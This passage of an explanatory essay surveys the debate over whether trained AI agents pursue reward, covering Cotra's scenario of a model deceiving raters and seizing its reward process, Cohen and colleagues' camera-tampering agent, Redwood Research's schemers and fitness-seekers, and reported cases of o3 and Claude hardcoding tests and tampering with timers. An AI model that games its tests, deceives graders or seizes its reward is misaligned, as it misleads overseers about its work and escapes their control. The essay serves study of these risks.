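gwern replied that the search corrects such errors. If capturing a piece in some position leads to defeat, a deep enough search finds the defeat and the program declines the capture. As the tree grows, it approaches the complete tree of the game, in which every line ends in a real win or loss and the network's estimates no longer matter. In his view the network only stores the results of past searches to save time, and adding a store of answers to a function doesn't change what the function computes. He pointed to a habit of Go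 programs that search in this way. When they are ahead, they give up territory to make the win more certain, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin. A program choosing between a 95% chance of winning by half a point and an 80% chance of winning by thirty points takes the half point.

That habit is good evidence for gwern's side, since a program that had only learned to value territory wouldn't give it away. His argument from the complete tree is weaker, because no program searches the whole game of Go, and when the search is limited, the network's mistakes affect which moves it plays. But AlphaZero's search also uses a reward that the rules of the game define inside its model. AlphaZero shows that a trained system can pursue what a reward function measures, but it doesn't show the system pursuing the signal in the computer that records the win, because its model of the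 world doesn't include that computer.

Turner's critics and defenders also disagree about whether researchers should have known this already. According to gwern, reinforcement learning researchers in the early 1990s expected model-free learning to be a first stage toward planning, and nobody he can think of claimed that it would lead to human-level AI on its own. One researcher who was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley from 2017 recalls that the most celebrated results of the mid-2010s came from systems like AlphaGo. These have a part that searches for the action with the highest value on some learned objective, so it was understandable to picture future AI as explicitly maximizing reward. He thinks that picture turned out to be wrong, because developers now train the best language models with variants of policy gradients.

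### A learner inside the network

Turner narrowed the essay to model-free policy gradients, but this does not answer gwern's other objection, that a model-free algorithm can train a network that has itself learned to plan for reward. Gwern's illustration uses a machine with two arms, of which the left usually pays out. Engineers use REINFORCE to train a simple network that receives no input and picks an arm, and it learns to pull the left one. When they stop training and swap the arms, the network keeps pulling the left arm forever, so reward is not its target in any sense.

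Now suppose the engineers train a recurrent network, which has a memory, and feed it the history of its own rewards. During training they swap the arms every so often. After training, they freeze the weights and swap the arms once more. The network pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets no reward, and then switches, though its weights have not changed. It has learned a procedure for finding which arm gives the reward and pulling it.

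The network must, in effect, have learned to track the odds that the arms have been swapped. Suppose the good arm gives a reward three times in four and the bad arm once in four, and the network starts out 99% confident that no swap has happened. A failure is three times as likely after a swap as before one, so each failure triples the odds of a swap, which start at 1 to 99. After four failures in a row the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%, and the network should keep choosing the same arm. After the fifth they are 243 to 99, or 71%, and it should switch. REINFORCE does not explicitly represent swaps or probabilities, but it favors a network that behaves this way because that network gets more reward than one that doesn't.

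gwern adds that if the engineers also gave the network a label saying which arm pays, it would learn to read the label and change arms without a single failure. He thinks even the memory is not strictly necessary, since a large enough network under continual training could use its own changing weights as a record. He also turns the evolution analogy around. Evolution is a model-free process that cannot plan, yet it produced people who plan, and who want to win when they play Go. So it doesn't follow from an algorithm's not pursuing reward that what it trains won't pursue reward either.

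This is a sound refutation of any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce reward optimizers, but it doesn't show how often such training produces them. In gwern's example the engineers put the reward into the network's input and kept changing where it came from, so the network could do well only by tracking it. A robot that always gets its reward for putting trash in the can doesn't need to track reward to do well. gwern grants that the inference fails in both directions. Once the recurrent network has solved the problem, engineers could replace it with a one-line rule that changes arms when recent rewards fall too low, and that rule would earn about as much reward with a tiny fraction of the computation. Training under pressure to save computation may produce the rule instead. He concludes that there is no sharp distinction, and that the result depends on the environment, the data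 and the amount of computation.

A modern language model falls somewhere between the two networks. Its input usually doesn't include a reward, but the model can adapt to that input without any change to its weights. The input also often includes things that resemble the label on the machine, such as the tests that will check the model's code or a description of how graders will mark an answer.

### The training game

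In a July 2022 essay, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the selection argument to an imagined company. The company competes with other firms, takes only the obvious safety precautions, and trains a model called Alex on a very wide range of computer tasks, with people rating its work. To do well at these tasks, Alex needs to understand the world, including that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what its raters are like. Cotra expects that it will then be "playing the training game", which means working out what gets a high rating and doing that.

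Her reason is the same as Christiano's. Raters have biases and blind spots, so the best-rated behavior is sometimes to flatter them or to hide a problem they wouldn't notice. A model that is always honest gets less reward in those cases than one that is dishonest whenever that earns more. If the company catches Alex deceiving someone and trains against it, the training discourages deception, but it also rewards a policy of deceiving people only when they won't find out. Cotra argues that once Alex and its copies are outside training and do most of the company's research, the best way to get a high reward could be to take control of the process that gives it and stop people from taking it back.

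Cotra did not claim that Alex must value reward for its own sake. It might want something else and pursue reward only to get through training. So her argument still holds if Turner is right about what agents value, provided the agent has some long-term aim that reward helps it achieve. This makes her warning stronger, but it also means the argument gives less support to the claim that reward is the target.

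Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the more direct claim in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. All the agent's experience fits two explanations, that it is rewarded for the number on the box or for the number the camera sees. A capable agent would want to know which is right, and it can find out by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

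The agent can test which number determines its reward by putting a paper that reads 1 in front of the camera, which takes little effort. Suppose the box reads 0.6. If the reward is the number on the box, the agent still gets 0.6. If the reward is the number the camera sees, the agent gets 1, and it can keep getting 0.4 more than before at every step. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would then want to keep the paper in place forever, and would use whatever resources it could get, including some that people need to live, to reduce the chance of anyone removing it.

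This essentially fills in the steps of the argument that AIXI, which Hutter devised, would wirehead. The conclusion follows from the paper's assumptions, which include an agent that forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person and plans rationally to get more of it. Turner rejects the assumption that training will produce an agent whose plans aim at reward. An agent that values what the magic box measures, perhaps because it first learned about reward as a result of clean floors and cured patients, would have no reason to use the piece of paper.

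Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds a view close to Cohen's. By Turner's account, Bengio told an alignment workshop in about 2023 that trained policies will by default maximize reward even outside the situations they trained in, and cited Cohen's paper on the next slide. Turner challenged him during questions and thought he seemed incredulous. Bengio later seemed to soften the claim, but Turner couldn't reconcile this with the slides. One LessWrong reader suggested that they were talking past each other, with Bengio describing what the training process tries to find and Turner describing what the trained policy does. Turner, who had been in the room, didn't think so.

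Bengio has continued to raise this worry. In 2024, he joined Cohen and others in proposing that governments stop companies from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, partly because such agents would have reason to prevent humans from interfering with their reward. In 2025, he and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, citing the danger of agents taking control of their reward as one reason. Bengio's view troubled Turner because Bengio influences policy. Turner does not want regulators to distrust a training method just because its inventors happened to choose words like "reward" and "agent".

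Terminology causes some of the confusion. Mikulik distinguished "optimized for" from "optimizing for", and the Berkeley researcher adds a third phrase that people confuse with them, "optimal for". A policy is optimal for reward if no other policy would score better. The policy that always pulls the left arm has been optimized for reward by training, and it is optimal for reward until the engineers swap the arms, but it is never optimizing for reward. He also warns that although policy gradients merely make rewarded behavior more common, it doesn't follow that they can never produce something that pursues reward.

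### Positions in between

Some writers accept Turner's point about today's agents but aren't much reassured by it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, the 2023 post that restated his claim more narrowly, gives a thought experiment in which alien scientists train a captive human to complete sentences in their language. After each wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. One day they leave the answer key where the captive can see it. The captive doesn't care about scoring well, but copies the answers anyway, perhaps with an occasional deliberate mistake, to avoid surgery and get out. The aliens end up with a captive who can't predict their language and may want to kill them.

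The captive pursues the score without valuing it, as Alex might in Cotra's story. According to the post, current systems are too simple to have values at all, so this is a problem for the future. The post predicts that methods designed to produce reward maximizers will get closer to doing so. For example, it predicts that an agent trained with Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans in it, would look more like a reward maximizer than the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on simple games.

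In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more systematic compromise, the behavioral selection model. They ask what a motivation must be like to survive training and keep shaping the AI's behavior after release. Each motivation leads to actions, the actions lead to a score, the score changes the weights, and the weights determine how the AI behaves once people use it. By analogy with evolution, a motivation is fit if the actions it leads to help it survive this process. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the model identifies three main families of motivations that are as fit as possible.

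Fitness-seekers want influence over the AI's later behavior, or something that directly leads to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want something that the influence would lead to. For example, a schemer that wants to control a government in ten years might behave well in training because it needs to get out of training before it can do so. The last family, kludges, are collections of separate motives that don't concern reward but together happen to produce the best-scoring behavior.

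The calculation about the graders left out kludges. It compared a reward predictor only with an honest task-doer, which scored lower. If the graders' mistakes all come from disliking long answers, liking a confident tone and confusing two units, then a model that writes briefly and confidently and uses the wrong unit also scores 1, without needing any concept of reward. Selection can't separate this model from the reward predictor, because the two behave differently only when somebody replaces the graders.

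Training can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behavior, so Mallen and Shlegeris say the outcome depends on implicit priors, their term for whatever else makes a network more likely to learn one motive than another. Redwood Research gives reasons to think these favor fitness-seekers. A single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and training strengthens a habit of thought more often if it is useful everywhere. A schemer has that simplicity too, but it also needs extra reasoning to conclude that it should seek reward only while this serves its real goal. If training never requires that reasoning, it may gradually disappear.

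One reader of *Fitness-Seekers* doubted that this simplicity matters much, because a goal helps a network only if it lets the network store its behavior more compactly than a collection of separate habits would. "I should do well on evaluations" is a very small part of what a model needs to know, since it still has to learn how to write the code, prove the theorem or satisfy the grader. This objection seems right for a narrow range of tasks, but it should weaken as the tasks and graders become more varied, because a model that can work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards doesn't have to learn as many separate habits.

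*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post by the model's proponents, says the model is quite predictive in the short to medium term but leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects. That omission matters to the dispute with Turner, whose blueberry agent avoids reward only because it reflects on what reward would do to it. Even if the model correctly predicts which motives training produces, it could be wrong about what an agent does with them after reflection.

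Redwood Research also argues that people who find reward seeking plausible should worry about its close relatives. The classic reward seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. But in standard policy gradients, the algorithm strengthens each action in proportion to its return, which is the reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward right after the action, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.8 and an action can bring either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 two steps later. The returns are 1 and 0.96. An agent that seeks the most reward over the episode waits for the 1.5, while an agent that seeks the highest return on the action takes the 1. Training favors the second agent because the algorithm uses return. When a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, with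 no discount, every action has the same return and the two agents behave identically.

Another related type of agent is the influence-seeker, which wants to keep affecting the AI's behavior and will give up reward to do so. What Redwood Research calls an honest test could distinguish it from an agent that wants reward now. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training process inside a sealed container, and watch what it does. The agent that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to discard it afterwards. An influence-seeker would leave the controls alone because it wants the developers to keep it. The test also fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and training a model on the results could teach it not to believe such offers.

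If developers notice that a model is seeking reward and keep training until the signs disappear, they may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer that shows no signs. Redwood is less worried that developers would miss reward seeking, which it thinks would probably become visible before it became dangerous. It also thinks that such a model has some useful properties. For example, a reward seeker assigned to monitor another copy of itself has little reason to cover for the copy, because it gets its own reward for an accurate report. A monitor like that might have changed the outcome in Cotra's scenario about Alex, but it helps only while developers can recognize bad behavior once the monitor points it out.

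The danger also depends on how long the model thinks its episode lasts. A model that gets its reward after building one piece of software has little time to take over anything. If it treats its whole time working at a company as one episode, taking over could be a way to score well. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders judges that training is most likely to produce agents that seek reward within the episode, particularly if developers train many agents together or keep training a model while people use it. Goals that reach beyond the episode might come from pretraining and survive if later training is weak. He thinks it moderately likely that such goals survive because the model behaves well on purpose to stop training from changing them. He says the overall answer is not obvious.

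### Where the sides part

Turner and his critics now agree on a good deal. He accepts that a language model knows about reward before anyone rewards it, and that training can strengthen its pursuit of reward. On the other side, Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and mentions inoculation prompting as something that might prevent them. With this technique, developers tell a model during training that an undesirable shortcut is acceptable in this case, so that a model with good motives can take it and still score well.

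Christiano and Turner still disagree about how well a difference in score predicts the outcome of training. Christiano expects the higher-scoring policy unless something gets in the way. Turner expects training to build on whatever thoughts the network was having when the reward came. For the trash robot, Turner's approach seems better, because a robot with no concept of reward can't start pursuing it just because that would score higher. For a language model, his approach no longer gives a clear answer, because the model can think about pleasing the grader as well as about solving the problem, and graders who make mistakes will keep rewarding the former when the two conflict. Christiano's argument then needs only time, a model that predicts its graders well, and mistakes too varied for a kludge to handle.

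The sides also disagree about future systems. gwern expects capable agents to plan, and thinks arguments about PPO have little bearing on them. A defender of Turner objects that appealing to future algorithms can excuse ignoring any present evidence. He says methods have changed less than the critics suggest, and cites a paper from the AI company Cohere which found that the older REINFORCE beat PPO at training language models on human preferences. But gwern's recurrent network was also trained with REINFORCE. If an old algorithm can train a new kind of agent, the algorithm's age is poor evidence about the agent's goals.

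Whether people are reward-seeking agents is disputed. A cognitive neuroscientist who worked on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, has argued on LessWrong that people pursue reward but do it badly. On this view, someone refuses a machine that would give them a lifetime of pleasure because the thought of abandoning their family is so painful that it overwhelms everything else they imagine. A more capable planner would add up the rewards more accurately and get into the machine. Another commenter replied that plenty of very intelligent people would refuse the machine, and that a slight tendency for smarter people to choose pleasure wouldn't make it the goal that everyone is heading for. In his view, people can adopt a life goal to meet a need and then pursue it for its own sake, even when it conflicts with that need.

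A commenter in the same discussion identified the main practical question as how well developers must guard the reward itself. If agents come to pursue reward, the code that calculates it needs protecting from the agent it trains, because a capable planner could find any flaw in it. The neuroscientist expects such agents but is less worried about wireheading, because an AI would have to do a lot of planning to keep its reward undisturbed, and any other motives it has, such as concern for people, would influence that planning. Turner's robot avoids the button for much the same reason.

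## What counts as seeking reward

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether his essay had been wrong. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, published some of the clearest numbers in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR searched the work of OpenAI's o3 for cheating and found it in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set. On one RE-Bench task, METR found cheating in all 21 runs.

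These numbers seem to count against the claim that trained agents don't pursue reward. Turner thinks the claim still holds, because he meant a different behavior by pursuing reward.

### Four ways to cheat on one task

Suppose a developer is training a model to speed up a program that sorts customer records. A scoring script runs the model's code on ten test files, checks the output against the right answers and times each run. A second model then reads the code and grades its clarity. The script combines the results into one number and writes it to a file, where the training algorithm reads it as the reward.

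The model could get a high reward dishonestly in at least four ways. It could write code that recognizes the ten files and prints the right answers without sorting anything, which programmers call hardcoding. It could make the clock report that almost no time had passed. It could work out what the second model rates highly and write that, whether or not the code is clear. Or it could open the file and replace the number with the largest one the computer can store.

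Models have already done versions of the first two. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a LessWrong post collecting such cases, describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a program seven times faster, then wrote the expected values into the code when further changes made it fail some tests. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a fast program for computing running totals. It could read the scoring script, which ran a reference solution first and then timed o3's. o3 had its program copy the reference solution's output and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. It eventually tampered with the time measurements, which let it set the recorded time to any value.

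According to the same post, a model hacks its reward when it does well on the literal measure and badly on what it stands for. All four behaviors fit this definition, and most people would call any of them reward hacking. Turner and many of his critics would also want to know why the model did it, and they disagree about which reasons count as seeking reward.

| Behavior | Turner in 2025: is the model optimizing the reward signal? | Critics who use a weaker sense: is it seeking reward? |
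|---|---|---|
| Hardcoding the test answers | No | Yes, if it does this for the score |
| Overwriting the timer | Disputed | Yes, if it does this for the score |
| Writing what the grader likes | Only if it wants the mark for its own sake | Yes, if it does this for the score |
| Editing the stored score | Yes, if it wants the number for its own sake | Yes, in a stronger sense |

Turner calls hardcoding specification gaming, and doesn't take it as evidence that the model cares about reward. The third behavior is harder to classify. A model that has picked up a habit of writing confident comments isn't optimizing reward in his sense. But a model might write fifty drafts and submit the one it predicts will score highest, because it wants a high score. Turner does count searching for whatever most pleases a particular grader as reward optimization.

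The weaker sense comes from a commenter on Turner's December 2025 post, who often says that reinforcement learning makes AIs want reward, meaning that the AIs do things that would make the *untampered* reward function give a higher value. In this sense, a model that hardcodes answers because it expects a better score is seeking reward, even though it never touches the file.

To another reader of the post, setting the timer to zero seemed more like hacking the reward than gaming a specification, and this uncertainty made the distinction seem less natural. A third commenter suggested tracing the chain of causes from the model's action, through its effects on the world, to the reward function's inputs and then its output. On this view the timer is an input, like a camera, so overwriting it belongs with hardcoding. But Cohen and colleagues' agent also interferes with an input, by holding a paper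 in front of the camera that reads its reward, and they meant it as a plain case of an agent pursuing the signal. The third commenter admitted that there are probably edge cases.

### The history of the label

Turner traces the confusion to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Its section on reward hacking covers wireheading and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people or programs aim at it. Amodei and his colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

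Some later writers separate reward tampering from gaming a reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, including preventing people from correcting the reward function. It explicitly excludes such gaming. DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block, so it flipped the block over. The distinction Turner drew in 2025 was therefore available before he wrote the reward essay.

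Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and it doesn't mention what the agent wants. It compares a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which measures what people care about. Write J̃(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J(π) for its total true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

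J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

Switching to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. Suppose a model can give up on the sorting program, speed it up partly or speed it up fully. The proxy scores these outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1, while their true values to the developer are 0, 0.9 and 1, because a partial improvement is nearly as useful as a full one. The proxy ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a model that always speeds the program up partly scores 0.5 and is worth 0.9, while a model that succeeds fully 60% of the time and otherwise gives up scores 0.6 and is worth 0.6. Training would favor the second model.

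Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can mix outcomes at random like this, almost any useful proxy can be hacked. Neither model in the example cheats or has beliefs about reward. The formal definition of hacking concerns a mismatch between two reward functions, which a network with no motives can exploit.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which came out two months after Turner's essay, adopted this meaning. In its hypothetical examples, a model rewarded for trading profits manipulates the stock market, and one rewarded for new scientific findings falsifies its data. Both models exploit a flaw in what the designers chose to reward, without tampering with the reward signal.

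Researchers had little reason to ask about motives in the older cases, since the Lego arm had found its trick by trial and error. The post that collected the coding cases argues that this has changed, because recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose. By 2025 people were also calling this "reward hacking", and a term that had described flawed reward functions began to sound like a description of what a model wanted.

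### Turner's defense

Turner answered on December 19, 2025. In the version on his own site, he writes that the cheating observed so far is "basically pure specification gaming", and that his essay was about agents that try to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks the word "reward" misled people, and that few would have concluded his essay was wrong if everyone had been saying that models game specifications a lot. He nearly reached that conclusion himself, and drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions had failed. He blames his own writing for part of the confusion.

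He had made the same distinction earlier in a comment on an OpenAI paper about cheating models. The paper compared the models to residents of Hanoi in 1902, who began farming rats when the government paid a bounty for each rat tail. Turner objected that the rat farmers already wanted money. A model doesn't start out wanting reward, he wrote, and the models in the paper were trying to pass tests but never stated that they wanted to do so to get reward.

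His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function. He grants that this covers only tampering. A model could also leave the reward mechanism alone and choose its answers because they will get the most reward. He says there are no experimental data on that, because nobody knows how to test reliably why a model did something. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

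These admissions limit what he can conclude, so the hedged version of his claim on his own site fits his evidence better than the version on LessWrong. On LessWrong he wrote, without qualification, that language models are not trying to literally maximize their reward signals. On his own site he begins the sentence with "As best we can tell" and acknowledges in the next one that models sometimes say they want high reward.

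He also made two predictions and gave the conditions under which each would fail. The first is that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. This prediction fails if a system that nobody instructed or fine-tuned to maximize reward chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and tries to influence the reward signal, for example by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. The result would have to appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication.

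The second prediction, about the cause of the behavior, fails only if the first one does and there is also evidence that the behavior didn't come from what the model had read about AIs. To provide that evidence, researchers could replicate the result in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI. They could also use a method that earlier work had found reliable to remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs and show that the behavior persists, or show by credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced it. Turner wants to distinguish the effect of reward from imitation of the reward-chasing AIs the model has read about.

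Turner deserves credit for publishing such conditions, since most participants in this dispute haven't said what would change their minds. But the threshold is high enough that a model that edited its stored score in 40% of cases would not disprove the first prediction, though its developers would probably stop using it. The condition about influencing the signal is also unclear. Overwriting a timer deceives the process that assigns reward, and arguably so does telling a grading model that an answer deserves a high score. Turner would have to say whether these count before anyone could use them to settle the prediction.

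### Whether the distinction matters

Some readers who replied to the December post agreed that current models aren't reward optimizers in Turner's sense, but thought he had understated the problem. One thinks o3 really does want to "solve the task", at least in certain coding contexts. It sometimes does strange things that training never specifically rewarded, if they fit its notion of solving the task. That notion is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, since it can include tampering with the testing code. This reader doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but expects that more training could turn capable models partly into fitness-seekers, the wider class that Redwood Research describes.

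The commenter who proposed the weaker sense asked what anyone should do differently on learning that a model was a true reward optimizer rather than a weak one. The commenter argued that the two would mostly behave the same way after release, since there would presumably be no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that a great deal would change. If developers were confident that a model wanted the signal itself, they could stop worrying that it had learned some unintended goal, and protecting the reward mechanism would become much more important. There might also be a reward signal after release if companies let models keep learning while people use them. The commenter accepted that last point but still thought a model in a real training system would have little chance to discover that it could overwrite its reward.

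Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives another reason to care which kind of model one has. An AI that only wants a grader to give its work a high score is easy to satisfy, because developers can give it the score without changing the weights of the model they release. If such an AI misbehaves, they could offer it high scores in return for cooperation. This wouldn't work on a model that has merely learned to make tests pass, because it doesn't value the score.

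Other readers thought Turner was too quick to dismiss literal reward seeking. The reader who said that people avoid drugs because they are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime found it natural for an AI to care about its literal reward, and had never understood why so many people think it implausible. Another pointed to obesity as a milder human case, in which people overeat food that companies have learned to make so that it triggers their sense of reward more strongly than anything their ancestors ate. This reader added that drugs make people less capable, while pursuing reward would probably make an AI more capable, so an AI might lack the main thing that holds people back.

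The food example is a better analogy for specification gaming than for reward seeking. Someone who eats too many doughnuts is responding to a flaw in what evolution made rewarding, and may be thinking only about the doughnut, so the example doesn't show that people want the reward apart from the food. The drug example is closer to what Turner denies, but whether it fits depends on how the brain's reward relates to pleasure, which he says he doesn't know.

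### Flawed rewards and gamed tasks

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, divides the subject differently. Its author credits Turner with pointing out the gap between what people call reward hacking and flawed rewards in training, and proposes two terms. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training strengthens a behavior that scores well under the reward function but is unwanted by the developers. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, such as making a set of tests pass.

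Nobody can diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation from a model's behavior alone, because it depends on the reward function used in training. It also doesn't have to involve cheating. For example, a model may overuse the word "genuinely" because its graders slightly favored it. Task gaming, in turn, can happen without a flawed reward. Researchers have increased it by training on documents about reward hacking, and even by training on correctly labeled outcomes. Some people suspect that accurate rewards teach models to be persistent, and that a persistent model cheats when it can't solve a problem honestly.

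METR saw o3 gaming tasks, but that doesn't show that o3 was seeking reward. The cheating doesn't prove that flawed rewards produced it. Even if they did, a flawed reward can strengthen a habit of hardcoding without making the model care about reward, just as the two-weight robot could learn to put trash away without caring about the button.

The post also argues that if cheating doesn't come only from flawed rewards, more reliable tests won't fully cure it, and developers may also need to make models less desperate to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. A model that subtly games its tasks could do particular harm in alignment research, where success is easier to fake than in research on making models more capable. For example, an AI doing this research might report that a new method improved a model's safety scores and leave out signs that the model had realized it was being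 tested.

The author accepts that the two categories are nearly the same in a model that seeks reward, since its task is then to score well in training, but thinks nobody has observed such a model yet. One commenter replied that when a model fully understands its own training, any exploitation of the reward is task gaming, and saw this as a reason to take reward seekers more seriously than Turner does. That conclusion also requires the model's understanding to affect its behavior, since a model could know that its graders like flattery and still flatter them only from habit.

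### What the 2022 essay covered

Much of *Reward is not the optimization target* supports Turner's account of what he meant. Its first claim is about valuing the reward signal for its own sake, and its main examples are a reward button, wireheading and drugs. Turner also recalls that the alignment researcher John Wentworth once criticized his plan for training an AI to care about diamonds because Turner hadn't explained why the AI wouldn't game its specification. Although Turner often cites the reward essay, he didn't cite it in his reply.

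The essay's definition of a reward optimizer is broader than that. It covers any agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Suppose one of the ten test files contains a wrong answer, so that a model that sorts every record correctly fails the test and one that hardcodes the wrong answer passes. By the 2022 wording, a model that reliably hardcodes in such cases is choosing reward over the task. Turner didn't require the agent to interfere with the signal in that definition, but he did in the conditions he published in 2025.

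His advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize also went further than the narrow claim about the signal. He argued that researchers weren't going to get an agent "which maximizes the explicitly specified reward function". In the sorting example, that function combines test results, time and clarity. An agent that maximized it would hardcode the answers and flatter the grader, but it would have no reason to edit the file, because that doesn't change what the function computes. So the advice is about agents that game specifications. The narrow claim can't justify it, because an agent could be indifferent to the signal and still exploit every flaw in the function.

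Turner's second claim in the essay, that designers should choose rewards for their effect on the agent, is a partial answer. A designer who followed it would ask which habits a flawed test will strengthen, and hardcoding is an obvious one. o3's honest work on most HCAST tasks also suggests that models don't come close to maximizing their reward functions. But a developer who took the advice at face value in 2022 would have spent less time looking for flaws in the reward, and those flaws mattered a great deal by 2025.

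The discussion under the essay also covered more than tampering. One commenter wrote a story about how a trained agent might pass up actions it knew would earn high reward, and offered it as a way agents could end up not wanting to game human approval, the third of the four behaviors. Turner edited the story and endorsed it as a plausible account of his view. He may remember his main point correctly, but the essay and its discussion gave readers good reason to think he was also predicting little specification gaming.

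A LessWrong user whose review had ranked "Reward is not the optimization target" among the best posts of the year later retracted the review, then restored it with a clarification. The user still thought the essay was right to deny that agents pursue reward by definition, but worried that casual readers of the review would conclude that reward-seeking behavior was unlikely. The user thought such behavior was very likely and cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of its tests as an example. Another commenter had objected to the title from the start because it suggests that there is only one optimization target, when the training algorithm and the policy may each have their own.

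gwern has made the harshest version of this complaint. When a reader in another thread remarked that, technically, reward is not the optimization target, gwern replied that this was "yet another example of why that was such a harmful essay". In his view Turner's claim applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete kind of agent, which includes neither people nor language models, and readers still come away with a "grossly inflated belief" in it. He added that language models do optimize reward, and that this is why Claude hacks its rewards.

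Gwern is right that readers have taken more from the essay than Turner now defends, but his account of language models is weaker. The essay's scope note names PPO and REINFORCE, and developers train language models with variants of these methods. Claude's cheating doesn't show that it optimizes reward either, because a model whose only goal is passing its tests would cheat in the same way. The claim also goes beyond gwern's own argument about learners inside networks, where he concluded that the result depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation.

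Another user asked gwern for theorems or papers and linked to the page with that longer argument. After reading some of it, the reader gwern had corrected concluded that reward is sometimes, but not always, the optimization target. Turner had written nearly the same thing in 2022: "It's true that reward can be an agent's optimization target".

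## What experiments on language models show about reward seeking

Turner and his critics both allow that reward can become a trained agent's target, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does. A language model that hardcodes test answers out of habit can write the same code as one that does it for the score. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change something that would affect only one model's behavior, such as the reward itself or what the model believes about its grader.

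### Editing the reward function

Turner relies most on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks that it could game. The early tasks offered mild ways to cheat, and the last one let Claude edit the code that computed its own reward. Turner reports that Claude changed the code in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was clearly broken.

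He had predicted that trained systems wouldn't want to tamper with their reward, and the result is evidence against the view that a model will take over its reward as soon as it can. But a rate this low can have several causes. Suppose Claude wanted reward in every trial, but noticed the chance to edit the code in only 1 trial in 50, expected the edit to work in 1 of every 10 of those, and then took the risk 1 time in 8. It would edit the code in 1 trial in 4,000. A model with no interest in reward could edit the code at the same rate if it occasionally changed files for no good reason.

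Mallen and Shlegeris raise a related problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. How well a model's desire for a higher stored reward survives training depends on how the model acts on it. If the model changes the number in a log file but not the reward that the training algorithm uses, the edit earns no extra reinforcement. Training could therefore produce a model that cares strongly about scores but seldom edits them.

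### Correct answers, suspicious reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025), a project that Turner mentored, tested his account of reward, in which training strengthens the thoughts that led to a rewarded answer. On this account, rewarding only honest answers could still teach a model to cheat if it was thinking about cheating when it wrote them.

The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a function that returns the smallest of three numbers came with a test that expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass that test only by adding a special case for those inputs. When told to pass the tests even if this meant adding special cases, the model cheated 28% of the time.

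They next built a set of 146 training answers with no cheating in it. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, used another model to remove any remaining cheats, and checked the results by hand, which caught two or three more. The model cheated less than before when they trained it on these answers with the original instruction attached. But when they trained it on answers of the same kind and removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt, it cheated significantly more than the untrained model on new problems of the same type.

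The reasoning accompanying the honest answers offers an explanation. The model mentions the tests in half of the traces, says it intends to pass them in 32%, and identifies the incorrect test in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered a workaround for the incorrect test and then wrote the correct function. Training without the instruction teaches a model to bring up such workarounds unprompted.

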